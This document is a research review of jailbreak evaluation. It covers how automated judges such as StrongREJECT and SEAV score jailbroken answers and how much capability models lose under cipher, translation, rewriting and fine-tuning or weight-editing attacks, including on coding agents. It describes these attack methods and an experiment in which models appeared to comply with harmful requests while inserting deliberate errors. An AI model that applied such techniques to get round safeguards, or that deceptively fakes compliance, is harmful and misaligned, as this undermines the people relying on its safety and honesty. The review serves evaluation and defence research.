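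High agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge can recognise wrong answers, because the people may not have been checking for them. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model complied, and could mark an answer as harmful even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions would fail. A judge could agree perfectly with these labels and still count every tidy but wrong answer as a success.

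### Checking steps against sources

Wu and colleagues built SEAV, short for Sequential Epistemic and Action-Level Validation, to check whether an answer would actually work. They count an answer as a success only if it is relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. SEAV has four stages:

1. A language model copies the steps out of the answer word for word. It also classifies the answer as an ordered procedure, an unordered list or a single block.
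2. It searches the web for evidence on each step, then decides whether the step is correct and whether it helps with the request.
3. If the answer is an ordered procedure, the model sees the steps in shuffled order and works out which must come before others. It then checks the original order against those requirements.
4. A final call to the model combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. An answer with a score above 0.25 passes.

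The final score is a judgment rather than an average, so one wrong step can make the whole answer fail if everything else depends on it. In the salt example, the second stage should mark 90 grams as wrong, and the last should score the answer low because that error spoils the solution.

Wu and colleagues tested SEAV and five other judges, all using the same language model, on 154 answers chosen because they were deliberately wrong. The answers came from an earlier experiment in which models could choose to appear to comply with a harmful request while including intentional errors. Ideally, a judge would pass none of these answers.

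A second test used 137 how-to procedures from the website wikiHow. The researchers prepared each procedure in its original order, in another workable order and in an impossible one, without rewording any step. A benign equivalent of an impossible order would be running a program before installing it. Among the procedures that each judge had passed in their original order, the researchers counted how many it rejected after each change.

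| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Rejected in an impossible order | Rejected in another workable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 57.8% | 71.9% | 26.6% |
| Single verdict with web search | 57.1% | 81.7% | 13.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 61.0% | 9.6% |

StrongREJECT passed almost every wrong answer. The low threshold probably explains part of this, since even an answer rated 3 for specificity and 2 for conviction scores 0.375 and passes. But it can't explain the result on order, because StrongREJECT's scores separated workable from impossible orders only slightly better than chance across all possible thresholds. StrongREJECT passed 136 of the 137 original procedures and changed its verdict on just two of those when the steps were put in an impossible order. SEAV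 also passed 136 of the originals, but changed its verdict on 83.

On a separate set of 262 answers with human labels, StrongREJECT matched 92.0% of the labels and SEAV matched 91.6%. StrongREJECT was therefore among the best judges by agreement with human labels, even though it was the worst at rejecting deliberately wrong answers. Researchers who validate a judge only against labels of this kind could easily miss this weakness.

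SEAV's advantage over simpler judges is less clear. On the ordering test, the single-verdict judge with web search rejected more of the impossible orders, though it also rejected slightly more workable ones. It had passed only 60 of the original procedures, against SEAV's 136, so the two judges' rejection rates come from different groups of answers. On the wrong answers, SEAV beat the same judge by 14.9 percentage points. Replacing the language model inside SEAV made a larger difference, reducing the share passed from 41.6% to 18.2% with the same search service.

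The 42.2% figure also isn't a pure error rate, because Wu and colleagues relied on the models' choice of the dishonest option and didn't check separately that each answer was wrong. Some of the 154 answers may contain errors too small to matter, and a judge could reasonably pass those.

When Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to older datasets, it rejected 58 of the 245 ordered procedures originally labelled as successful attacks. The share rejected ranged from 0% in one dataset to 51.0% in another. Nobody has independently determined whether SEAV or the original label was right in each case.

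### What the step checks miss

SEAV's order check applies only to ordered procedures, which made up 39.9% of the 807 jailbroken answers that Wu and colleagues sampled. SEAV does not assess whether steps were the right form for an answer. If a user asks for a letter of complaint and gets five correct pieces of advice instead, the answer could pass every factual check, and only the judgment of relevance could reveal that the letter is missing.

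SEAV checks code less closely than it checks a procedure. When an answer consists mainly of code, SEAV treats the whole answer, including any explanation around the code, as a single step. It doesn't check the order of anything within that step, and it gives a long program a single verdict on its facts, just as it would one sentence of advice. One of its two search methods uses only the first 300 characters of the step as the query, which in a program may be little more than comments and imports. Unlike tests of working software, SEAV doesn't run the code, so it could easily miss a bug further down.

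Automatic judges can also pass vague instructions. In a follow-up check of 553 answers, a language model judged that only 60.3% of those within scope had enough detail to use. Wu and colleagues found that SEAV could pass instructions such as "tighten until secure", which may be true and in the right place but leave out what the reader needs to know. Such advice suits a fixed skeleton because it remains true for many tasks.

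The pipeline's stages also introduce errors. In a small check, both reviewers accepted the extracted steps for only 11 of 19 answers, but the final score for 16. In a larger check of 63 answers, a majority of up to three reviewers accepted the extraction for 93.7% and the final score for 98.4%. The stricter rule in the first check explains some of the difference. SEAV costs about $200 per 1,000 answers, which makes it impractical for an attack that generates thousands of candidates.

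### Preferences for length and layout

Besides overlooking errors, a judge might give extra credit for the layout itself. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple code for headers, lists and bold type. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. A judge unaffected by layout would score 0, and one that always chose Markdown would score 1. The paper tested the effect of length the same way, using pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other.

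| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, but their preferences on length varied. On 30 of the pairs, those four judges chose Markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. All five judges are now old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

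*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also found that models strongly preferred lists, a preference people largely shared. The models it tested preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. When only one of two answers in their training data had a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Judges' preference for lists may therefore come partly from people, but their tolerance of vague answers is harder to explain that way.

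Evidence on length is more mixed. In spoken conversations, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a 17.3% preference for longer responses among language-model judges and a 12.9% preference among people. Nguyen and colleagues asked three small models to rate answers from 1 to 10, before and after the answers were padded with words that added no information. The padding raised two models' average ratings by 0.18 and 0.21 points and lowered the third's by 0.28. Deliberate errors in reasoning lowered all three models' averages, by 1.12 to 4.53 points. These judges had a good reference answer to compare with, which a jailbreak judge usually lacks.

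*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which rich formatting and invented references swayed both human and language-model judges. These findings make it plausible that a tidy structure helps a bad answer get scored as a success. But the research used ordinary questions rather than harmful ones, and a judge that prefers a list when comparing two answers might ignore it when deciding whether an answer is harmful.

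The most direct test on safety judges found no such advantage for lists. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half harmful and half safe, as bullet points, as news and as stories. A human reader confirmed that almost all the labels still applied. With bullet points, all four judges became very slightly more accurate, and none flagged more safe answers as harmful. Stories had a larger effect, with one judge missing 36% of the harmful answers instead of 12%.

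Those results count against a simple claim that safety judges reward lists, but each group had only 50 answers, so a change of two percentage points is a single answer. The test also measured whether judges could tell harmful answers from safe ones, and a wrong but willing answer might count as harmful by that standard. None of these studies gave a jailbreak judge the same useless content with and without the skeleton, which would be necessary to find out whether layout helps useless answers pass.

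Length didn't affect the safety judges consistently either. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage to the end of each answer, one judge missed every harmful answer, but another missed fewer than before. Whether optimising an attack against a judge leads to longer answers might therefore depend on the judge.

### When a useless answer still counts

There is a good argument for counting some useless answers as successes. If a developer wants to know whether safety training holds, any answer to a request the model should have refused is a failure, even if its instructions don't work. Wu and colleagues accept this and describe SEAV as a supplement to refusal tests. For the most dangerous requests, such as those about weapons of mass destruction, they say a model should refuse whether or not its answer would be correct. A wrong answer may also show only that this model lacked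 the knowledge, and a more capable model with the same weakness could give a correct one.

Correctness matters even less when the text itself does the harm. A threatening letter can frighten its recipient even if it contains no true statements or workable steps. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state their definition of success and not apply one made for one kind of harm to every other kind.

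The argument doesn't justify treating the resulting success rate as a measure of useful help. A test of refusal would count all 154 deliberately wrong answers as failures of safety training, because the models didn't refuse, even though the attacker got nothing reliable and the models may have withheld the correct information on purpose. SEAV can't distinguish a deliberate error from an accidental one, because it is given only the answer.

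## How much usefulness do models lose when an attack succeeds?

A model that answers under a jailbreak may keep nearly all of its normal accuracy or lose more than 90% of it, depending on the attack, the model and the task. Attacks that add text around a question and leave it readable often reduce usefulness only slightly. Attacks that rewrite or encode the question can reduce it greatly, though the most capable models tested handle most encodings well. These studies measured whether answers were correct or how highly a judge rated them, but not how they were laid out.

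### Separating willingness from ability

A poor answer to a forbidden request may come from missing knowledge or deliberate withholding rather than from damage done by the attack. To measure how much the attack itself reduces usefulness, researchers have to keep the model's willingness to answer constant while they add the attack.

In 2024, Souly and colleagues did this in two ways. In one experiment, they applied 37 attacks to 313 forbidden requests and used their StrongREJECT rubric to rate the answers from Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. Dolphin was willing to answer the requests without an attack, so differences in score between attacks should reflect differences in its ability.

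The other experiment used GPT-4o, an ordinary model with its safety training in place, and applied the attacks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Attacks that more often got ordinary models to answer forbidden requests also tended to lower both Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's accuracy.

An earlier test by Souly and colleagues gives a better idea of the size of the loss. They tested GPT-4 on 168 MMLU questions under each of ten attacks. Without an attack, it got 78% right. Translating the questions into Hmong or Zulu reduced this to below 50%, and a simple letter-substitution cipher reduced it to 35%, a relative loss of 55%. The researchers counted only answers that chose one of the options, so the drop doesn't come from replies that failed to choose. With 168 questions, chance could move a score by about seven points either way, far less than the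 43 points lost under the cipher.

The evidence that models lose ability is stronger than the evidence linking that loss to overcoming refusals. Souly and colleagues measured willingness by searching for refusal phrases, so an attack that scrambles a request so badly that models cannot decode it can seem very good at overcoming refusals and very bad for ability. Dolphin scored close to zero under several encodings for this reason. Its scores are also less reliable than the MMLU results because they depend on a judge's ratings rather than known answers.

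When Souly and colleagues took the highest-scoring attack for each forbidden request, the average rubric score was at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three ordinary models they tested. An attacker who can try many attacks and recognise the best answer may therefore lose little usefulness. But picking the highest of 37 scores also favours answers that the judge overrated.

### The jailbreak tax

GPT-4o would have answered the MMLU questions without an attack, so that test did not measure how much usefulness is lost when an attack overcomes a refusal. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this by making models refuse harmless questions and then attacking them. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school-level word problems from a collection called GSM8K, and competition mathematics at three levels of difficulty.

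They used three methods to make models refuse:

- An instruction that the attacker couldn't change told the model not to answer questions on the subject. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school problems.
- Further training on examples of refusals had a similar effect, with the same model refusing 95.5%.
- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the safety training it already had. They reworded the school problems to mention dangerous things without changing the arithmetic, and the model refused 92.8% of them.

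Rewording a problem can make it harder or spoil it, so the researchers also wrote fantasy versions about unicorns and magic potions. They kept a dangerous-sounding problem only if the model could solve its fantasy version, and used the model's accuracy on the fantasy versions as the baseline.

The calculation has three steps:

success rate = questions answered / questions asked

attacked accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

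jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − attacked accuracy) / baseline accuracy

A model counts as having answered only if its response follows a prescribed format. For the school problems, the response had to end with "The answer is:" and a number. In one place the paper describes a successful attack as one that produces the correct answer in this format. By that description, accuracy under attack would always be 100%, so the formulas make sense only if wrong answers in the right format also count as answers.

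Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the school problems. Suppose an attack gets it to answer 600 of the 1,000 problems and 300 of those answers are right. The success rate is 60% and the attacked accuracy is 300/600, or 50%. The tax is (93.9 − 50)/93.9, or about 47%. If the researchers had counted the 400 unanswered problems as wrong, accuracy would have been 30% and the tax about 68%. They left those problems out so that an attack's failure to get answers wouldn't be counted as a loss of accuracy.

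Leaving out unanswered questions can bias the result if the model answers mostly the easy ones, because the baseline covers all questions. The tax also depends on the kind of test. A model with no knowledge left would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 79.2% of the biosecurity questions right, so pure guessing would give a tax of about 68%. On word problems, where guessing almost never works, the tax can approach 100%. A tax of 60% would therefore be close to total loss on the biosecurity questions but not on the word problems.

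### Similar success, very different losses

When Llama 3.1 70B had the instruction forbidding it to answer, the least damaging attack was a second instruction telling it to answer after all, which did not reduce accuracy on biosecurity or school mathematics. Retraining the model to answer again reduced accuracy only slightly, as did filling the prompt with examples of answered questions. An attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request removed 91% of the accuracy on school mathematics, leaving only about 8% of answers right. Elsewhere in the paper, Nikolić and colleagues put the largest loss at 92%.

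An attack's success rate gave little indication of how much accuracy the model lost. On the biosecurity questions, retraining and the rewriting attack had similar success rates but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Two rewriting attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the problems, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Harder problems didn't lead to larger losses. On the hardest competition problems, the rewriting attack reduced the model's accuracy by more than 80% and two others reduced it by more than 40%. But the rewriting attack caused its largest loss on the school problems.

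Nikolić and colleagues found little sign that making the models refuse had damaged them before any attack. The models' accuracy on unrelated subjects barely changed. Some attacks also restored almost all of the original accuracy, which would have been impossible if the models had lost the ability to answer correctly.

In one published example of such a loss, a reworded problem asked how much more one worker would earn than another after 20 shipments and several pay rises. The model solved the fantasy version correctly, answering 20 kilograms. Under attack, it gave a detailed explanation but applied some of the pay rises to the wrong shipments and answered 7 kilograms. A reader who didn't check the arithmetic could easily accept that answer.

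The rewriting attack may do so much damage because it changes the question. Dropping a number from a word problem, or changing a condition, changes its answer. In some versions of the attack, Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the rewriting model to change only the text around the question. One attack with that instruction still had one of the two highest jailbreak taxes on school mathematics. Either the rewriting model didn't always follow the instruction, or the new text was distracting enough to cause mistakes.

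Souly and colleagues had rated the same kind of rewriting attack among the most effective. The two results are compatible, because a loose paraphrase can do less damage to a request for general advice than to a word problem with one right answer.

### Smaller losses in more capable models

*The Jailbreak Tax* tested Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost about as much usefulness as the smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested five of its Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which they also ran at maximum thinking effort.

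They applied 28 attacks to five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. The questions were harmless, as in the MMLU experiments, so the results show what an attack does to accuracy whether or not it would get a forbidden request answered. For each attack, the researchers tried ten ways of asking, such as having the model answer at once, reason first or decode the question first. They kept the highest accuracy of the ten, and chose the baseline in the same way. They then calculated

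relative loss = 1 − (best attacked accuracy / best baseline accuracy)

This resembles the jailbreak tax, except that both accuracies cover every question, including any the model failed to answer. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5: baseline → attacked | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, maximum effort: baseline → attacked | Relative loss |
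|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (mostly recall) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0.0% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios (planning gene cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |

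Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 comes from one set, CloningScenarios. Without it, the average would be about 3.5%. The baseline accuracies suggest that the set has only 33 questions, so one question moves a score by about three points. Extra thinking raised the baseline accuracy on that set from 75.8% to 97.0% and the attacked accuracy from 62.7% to 73.2%. Because the baseline rose more, the relative loss grew even though the attacked model answered more questions correctly.

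An attacker probably cares more about how good the answers are than about how much better they could have been, so a stronger model can still be the better choice even if it loses more of its accuracy under attack. On all five sets, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort was more accurate on average under attack than Sonnet 4.5 was without one.

Averages over 28 attacks also hide large differences between them. Nineteen of the attacks used ciphers, and a few of those remained difficult for every model. Attacks without ciphers generally caused losses of less than 10% on every model above Haiku 4.5. One of them adds an automatically optimised string to the question and caused almost no loss on any model. Another places an optimised prefix before the question and caused a 2% loss on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The rewriting attacks in *The Jailbreak Tax* also use automated search, yet they caused some of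 the largest losses. How an attack changes the question therefore seems to matter more than whether it is optimised.

### Reasoning, recall and long tasks

Zhu and colleagues also found larger losses on questions that need more reasoning. They estimated this need by comparing each model's best accuracy with its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. The difference was about 1 percentage point for WMDP Bio and 25 points for GPQA Diamond. The average loss across all the models was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

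The order wasn't perfect, and Haiku 4.5 lost about as much on recall as on most of the reasoning sets, probably because it often failed to decode the question at all. The five sets also differ in length and subject, so Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. They think a complicated attack may use up some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes then accumulate, but they didn't test this directly.

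Attacks that added more text tended to reduce usefulness more. Across the 28 attacks, the rank correlation between added length and lost usefulness was 0.69, where 1 would mean that a longer attack always caused a greater loss. The correlation also held within the ciphers and within the other attacks, so it doesn't arise only because ciphers are long.

Losses may be larger when a model carries out a long task with tools. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse requests 30 open-ended biology research tasks under each of nine attacks. Its average score fell by 40.0% from a baseline of 58.6%. The loss ranged from 1.7% for one simple cipher to 75.6% for an attack built from a long series of examples.

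The researchers adapted the attacks to this setting, and some of the damage may come from the adaptation. They told the model to work in cipher throughout, but it reverted to plain text in a quarter to three quarters of its turns. The optimised prefix, which had barely reduced usefulness on single questions, made the model lose track of its instructions. An attack designed for long tasks might do less damage. *The Jailbreak Tax* mentions an earlier study of such tasks that found little loss but tested only one attack.

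### Why the two studies disagree about capability

Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. The largest losses in *The Jailbreak Tax* came from rewriting the question, and a more capable model can't recover a number that the rewriter has removed. None of the 28 attacks in the Anthropic study needs a language model to write it. Most encode the question by fixed rules, so all the information is still there for a model that can decode it. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three models and found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and correct answers. Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, so capability helps directly with this kind of attack.

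The studies also cover different ranges of ability. On the biosecurity questions, the largest Llama model scored 82.8% without an attack. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the Anthropic study, scored 82.2% on biology questions from the same collection. The testing conditions weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that the range in *The Jailbreak Tax* ended roughly where the range in the Anthropic study began. Larger models may start to resist attacks only above that level.

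The measured loss also depends on how each study scored answers. The Anthropic study kept the best result from ten prompts, which raises an attacked model's score, especially when one of the prompts tells it to decode the question first. That prompt most often worked best for the more capable models, while Haiku 4.5 most often did best when it answered immediately. *The Jailbreak Tax* did not search for the best prompt, but it excluded unanswered questions from its accuracy figures, which tends to make losses look smaller.

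The studies' results therefore don't conflict for any attack that both tested on comparable models, and both found that some attacks barely reduce usefulness. Neither study ran the rewriting attacks on a model as capable as Opus 4.6, which would show whether more capable models also lose less usefulness under those attacks. For ciphers and fixed templates, the newer results are a better guide to current models, but they come from a single model family, and all the models in both studies are now old.

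### Altering the model instead of the prompt

Someone who has a copy of a model can remove its refusals by training it or editing its weights. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of doing this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained one copy of each on harmful answers, trained another with a reward from a judge that favoured harmful answers, and edited the weights of a third to suppress refusal. All of the altered models scored between about 4.6 and 5 out of 5 for compliance with harmful requests, but their scores on ordinary tests were very different.

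| Model | School mathematics (Llama / Qwen) | Following instructions (Llama / Qwen) | Everyday common sense (Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.6 / 71.3 | 60.3 / 68.9 | 71.7 / 65.7 |
| Trained by reward | 81.5 / 69.4 | 60.9 / 66.8 | 65.4 / 71.7 |
| Edited to suppress refusal | 84.2 / 69.4 | 60.9 / 69.5 | 72.0 / 65.3 |
| Trained on harmful answers | 0.7 / 9.1 | 23.6 / 24.9 | 49.5 / 57.4 |

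Training on harmful answers reduced Llama's accuracy in school mathematics by 99% and Qwen's by 87%. It also reduced Llama's score on a programming test from 68.3 to zero. The other two attack methods reduced each model's accuracy in school mathematics by less than 4%. If harmful compliance had been the only measure, all three methods would have appeared about equally effective.

Retraining on examples doesn't always ruin a model. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, retraining reduced usefulness only slightly, but the examples there were correct answers to the kind of question in the test. Kabir and Tiganj used only 64 harmful requests for their main comparison, and a model trained heavily on such a small set can easily lose other skills. Different examples or gentler training might have done less damage.

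*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) also reports small losses from editing. After a similar edit to six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions fell by at most 2.1 points and rose slightly in four of the models. Math tests may reveal damage that MMLU misses. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) describes the math benchmark GSM8K as particularly sensitive, because a small disturbance early in a chain of steps can spoil the final answer.

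Researchers can use an edited model that keeps its abilities to see what the original could have done if it hadn't refused, which is why *Willing but Unable* (2026) edited models that write code. Such a model could serve as a matched baseline for a prompt-based attack, provided the edit hasn't changed the layout of its answers.

### What these tests can miss about layout

Tests with fixed answers measure lost correctness well because they reduce each answer to a letter or a number, but this also discards the answer's layout. In the MMLU test of edited models, the researchers let each model write only four tokens (words or pieces of words) and took the first letter from A to D as its answer. The score would have been the same even if a model had started giving every longer answer the same headers and five numbered steps.

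Format collapse is hard to detect, even in longer answers, if the test specifies their format. *The Jailbreak Tax* required a set closing line for the school problems, and the Anthropic study required an answer letter between two tags, so identical endings may come from the instructions. Researchers could still examine the rest of each answer, but neither study reports doing so.

These rules can also make a formatting fault look like a change in something else. Suppose a model normally solves 90 of 100 word problems. Under attack, it gives 60 answers with the required closing line, and 54 of those are right. The other 40 answers contain the right number, but in the middle of a numbered list and without the closing line.

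| How the test treats the 40 answers | Accuracy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out, as the jailbreak tax does | 54/60 = 90% | 0% |
| Counts them as wrong | 54/100 = 54% | 40% |
| Finds the number wherever it is | 94/100 = 94% | None |

The fault would appear only as a lower success rate in the first row, but would make the model look worse at mathematics in the second. The Anthropic study used a whole-set score like the one in the second row, but five of its ten ways of asking included a separate request for the final letter. That request could recover an answer from almost any layout, which would hide the fault completely.

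The collapse of the models trained on harmful answers raises the same difficulty. They lost nearly all their accuracy in school mathematics, where they had to write out a solution, but much less in common sense, where tests normally compare the probabilities that a model assigns to ready-made options. They may have lost the ability to do arithmetic, or they may have answered word problems in the style of their training examples, without ever giving a number. Their low scores for following instructions fit either explanation, since a model can fail to follow an instruction about form in many ways. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, but reading the answers would.

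High accuracy is also poor evidence that layouts have stayed varied. The models trained by reward kept most of their accuracy, although training against a judge's score is one of the most likely causes of a narrower layout. Kabir and Tiganj scored the mathematics with a flexible method that extracts a number from the answer, so a model could have used a single template for every answer and kept its score.

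The closest thing to direct evidence about format is Souly and colleagues' observation that Dolphin's answers often got worse when an attack told it to write a poem first or to format its answer as an encyclopedia article. Dolphin understood these instructions and tried to follow them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the loss. But the attacks explicitly asked for the format, and writing a poem also adds a second task. The researchers didn't compare the same attack with and without its formatting instructions.

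A model can also be accurate when told to use a fixed layout. One of the ten prompts in the Anthropic study asked for three numbered parts covering key concepts, analysis and answer. Without any attack, this prompt gave the best score in 5 of the 30 combinations of model setting and question set. Some of those wins may be luck, because the researchers picked the best of the ten prompts by their scores on those same questions. Still, a fixed layout suits multiple-choice questions well enough, since the answer needs only one letter.

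## Why can code requests lose more than requests for instructions?

Code requests can lose more usefulness because a program has to work as a whole, and the computer running it can't fill in missing parts. Someone who asked for instructions can often guess what a vague step means, and a list of steps is the right kind of answer for them. But if they asked for a program and got a list of steps, they still have to write the program. Researchers have found that coding models agree to help much more often than they produce code that runs, but nobody has traced this gap to a fixed format.

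### What a list of steps removes

How much usefulness format collapse removes depends on what the user needed. Nobody has tested all the kinds of request below under one fixed template, so the entries in the last column are inferences.

| Request | What makes an answer usable | What a fixed list of steps removes |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure (how to bleed a radiator) | Correct steps in a workable order, with enough detail | Very little, unless the task branches or needs more steps than the template has |
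| Facts (why leaves change colour) | True statements that answer the question | Some of the connections between the statements |
| Persuasive prose (a speech asking the council for a pedestrian crossing) | A finished text whose argument builds and suits its audience | The speech itself, or its flow if the text is cut into steps |
| Code (a function that converts dates) | A complete program that gives the right result | The program, or its continuity |
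| Work with tools (booking a meeting room) | The right actions, in order, each using the results of earlier ones | The actions, and any chance to react to their results |

Factual answers lose fairly little usefulness when written in the template because each statement can be true on its own. Jailbroken models also tend to lose less accuracy on recall than on reasoning. Persuasive prose is more likely to lose usefulness, for the same reason as the letter of complaint in the earlier example.

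Requests that require tools should be as vulnerable to format collapse as requests for code. A model that uses tools, called an agent, sends commands to other programs, reads the results and decides what to do next. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful agent tasks, each requiring two to eight tools, and a harmless version of each. Its grading rules check, for example, whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and sent a message to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. An agent that just listed the steps would score close to zero because it would not have carried them out.

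Jailbroken agents did much better than that. Under a simple jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful *AgentHarm* tasks it didn't refuse, against 82% on the harmless versions, so it was still carrying out the work, whatever layout its messages had. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found a 40% loss on long biology tasks, far above the same model's 8–15% on single questions, but some of their attacks made the agent work in cipher. The *AgentHarm* tasks were fairly easy and used simulated tools, so neither result shows how much an agent would lose on difficult work under a plainer attack.

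Errors also do more damage in code because its parts depend on one another. Suppose an answer contains 20 details and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. On average, 19 will be right. An explanation of why leaves change colour would still be mostly correct, but a program that fails when any one detail is wrong would work only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Some procedures are just as fragile, but many tolerate a vague or slightly wrong step.

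Code may lose more usefulness than instructions in the answer as delivered, but it may also be easier to repair, at least for someone who can program. When a program crashes, the user knows something is wrong, and the error message often identifies the line. A competent programmer may then fix it in a minute. An error in a list of instructions can go unnoticed until the user has followed it.

### From a description to a working program

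"The model answered the coding request" can mean several things. The table uses the earlier example of a function that converts dates in different styles to a single style.

| What the answer offers | How far it gets |
|---|---|
| "Step 3: convert each date with a suitable library" | It describes a program but contains no code |
| A function with the words "Step 4" in the middle of it | It contains code, but the code doesn't parse |
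| A function that relies on another function the answer never defines | It parses, but stops with an error when it runs |
| A function that returns every date unchanged | It runs, but doesn't do what the user asked |
| A function that returns the right date for every test input | It passes its tests |

Code parses if it follows the grammar of its programming language, but it can still refer to things that don't exist. Running the code exposes many of these errors. Checking whether it does its job requires unit tests, which call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. SEAV treats a whole program as a single step and never runs it, so it could easily confuse the last three rows.

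A fixed layout most obviously causes the problem in the first row, but it can also cause those in the next two. A five-step template might split one function across three steps, with a sentence of explanation between the pieces, so the user has to reassemble it. In Python, indentation is part of the grammar, so code that a model has indented to fit under a list item may stop working when the user copies it out.

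Even ordinary layout marks can break code. *LatentMD* (2026) tested harmless requests whose text contained the same mark that opens and closes a block. In Python, three quotation marks can do both, so a stray set inside the block ends it too early. In one condition, 97.8% of the outputs from small models parsed, compared with 31.7% from the largest ones. Two of the four large models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never produced output that parsed. The problem did not occur in JSON, a data format whose blocks open and close with different marks. The models were not under attack, and the test was built to provoke the fault, so it shows only that the fault is possible.

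Running is a much weaker achievement than doing the task. This function is valid Python and runs without an error:

```python
def convert_date(text):
    return text
```

A program that only returns the user's input is a no-op, meaning that it does nothing useful. It can still pass any check that looks only for errors. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests of secure code, where a no-op counts as secure because it has nothing to exploit. Researchers dealt with this by requiring code to be both secure and functionally correct.

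The usual measure of functional correctness, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes a set of unit tests. It can miss errors that the tests don't cover. If every test date has a day above 12, a function that confuses days with months in "03/04/2026" could still pass them all. A correct program may also fail because the test computer lacks a library or an internet connection.

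### Counting the losses

Suppose researchers send a jailbroken model 100 harmless coding requests, which serve as proxy tasks, and count how many answers survive each check.

| Check | Answers left | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent | 100 | |
| No refusal | 95 | 95% |
| Contains code | 60 | 63% |
| Parses | 45 | 75% |
| Runs without an error | 30 | 67% |
| Passes unit tests | 18 | 60% |

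A judge that looks only for refusals would report a success rate of 95%. Suppose also that a matched baseline answers all 100 requests and 80 of its programs pass. The jailbreak tax compares accuracy among answered requests, so

attacked accuracy = 18/95 = 18.9%

jailbreak tax = (80 − 18.9)/80 ≈ 76%

The attack got past nearly every refusal and removed about three quarters of the usefulness.

Researchers who tested only the 60 answers that contained code would understate the loss. They would find an accuracy of 18/60, or 30%, and a loss of 62.5%, but they would have excluded the 35 answers that described a program without writing one, which is the failure that a fixed list of steps most directly causes.

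If those 35 answers had contained code that passed as often as the rest, the loss would have been 62.5% instead of 76%. By this rough estimate, missing code accounts for about 14 percentage points, and most of the loss comes from code that didn't parse, run or work. The template could have caused some of those failures too, by cutting up the functions, so the counts alone don't show how much of the loss is due to format.

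A user can also run the code and ask again if it fails. If every request had the same 18.9% chance of yielding a working program, and each attempt were independent, at least one of five attempts would work about 65% of the time. Format collapse would undermine that calculation, because asking again doesn't help when a model answers a request with the same five steps of advice every time.

### What JAWS-Bench found

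Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, measured most of these stages on malicious requests. They tested seven language models as coding agents that could create files, edit them and run commands. Their benchmark, JAWS-Bench, has three settings. The empty setting has 182 written requests, each given to the agent without any files. The single-file setting has 100 partly written programs for the agent to complete. The multi-file setting has 180 larger projects, each with one function missing.

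Every result goes through up to four judges:

1. The refusal judge, a language model, decides whether the agent complied.
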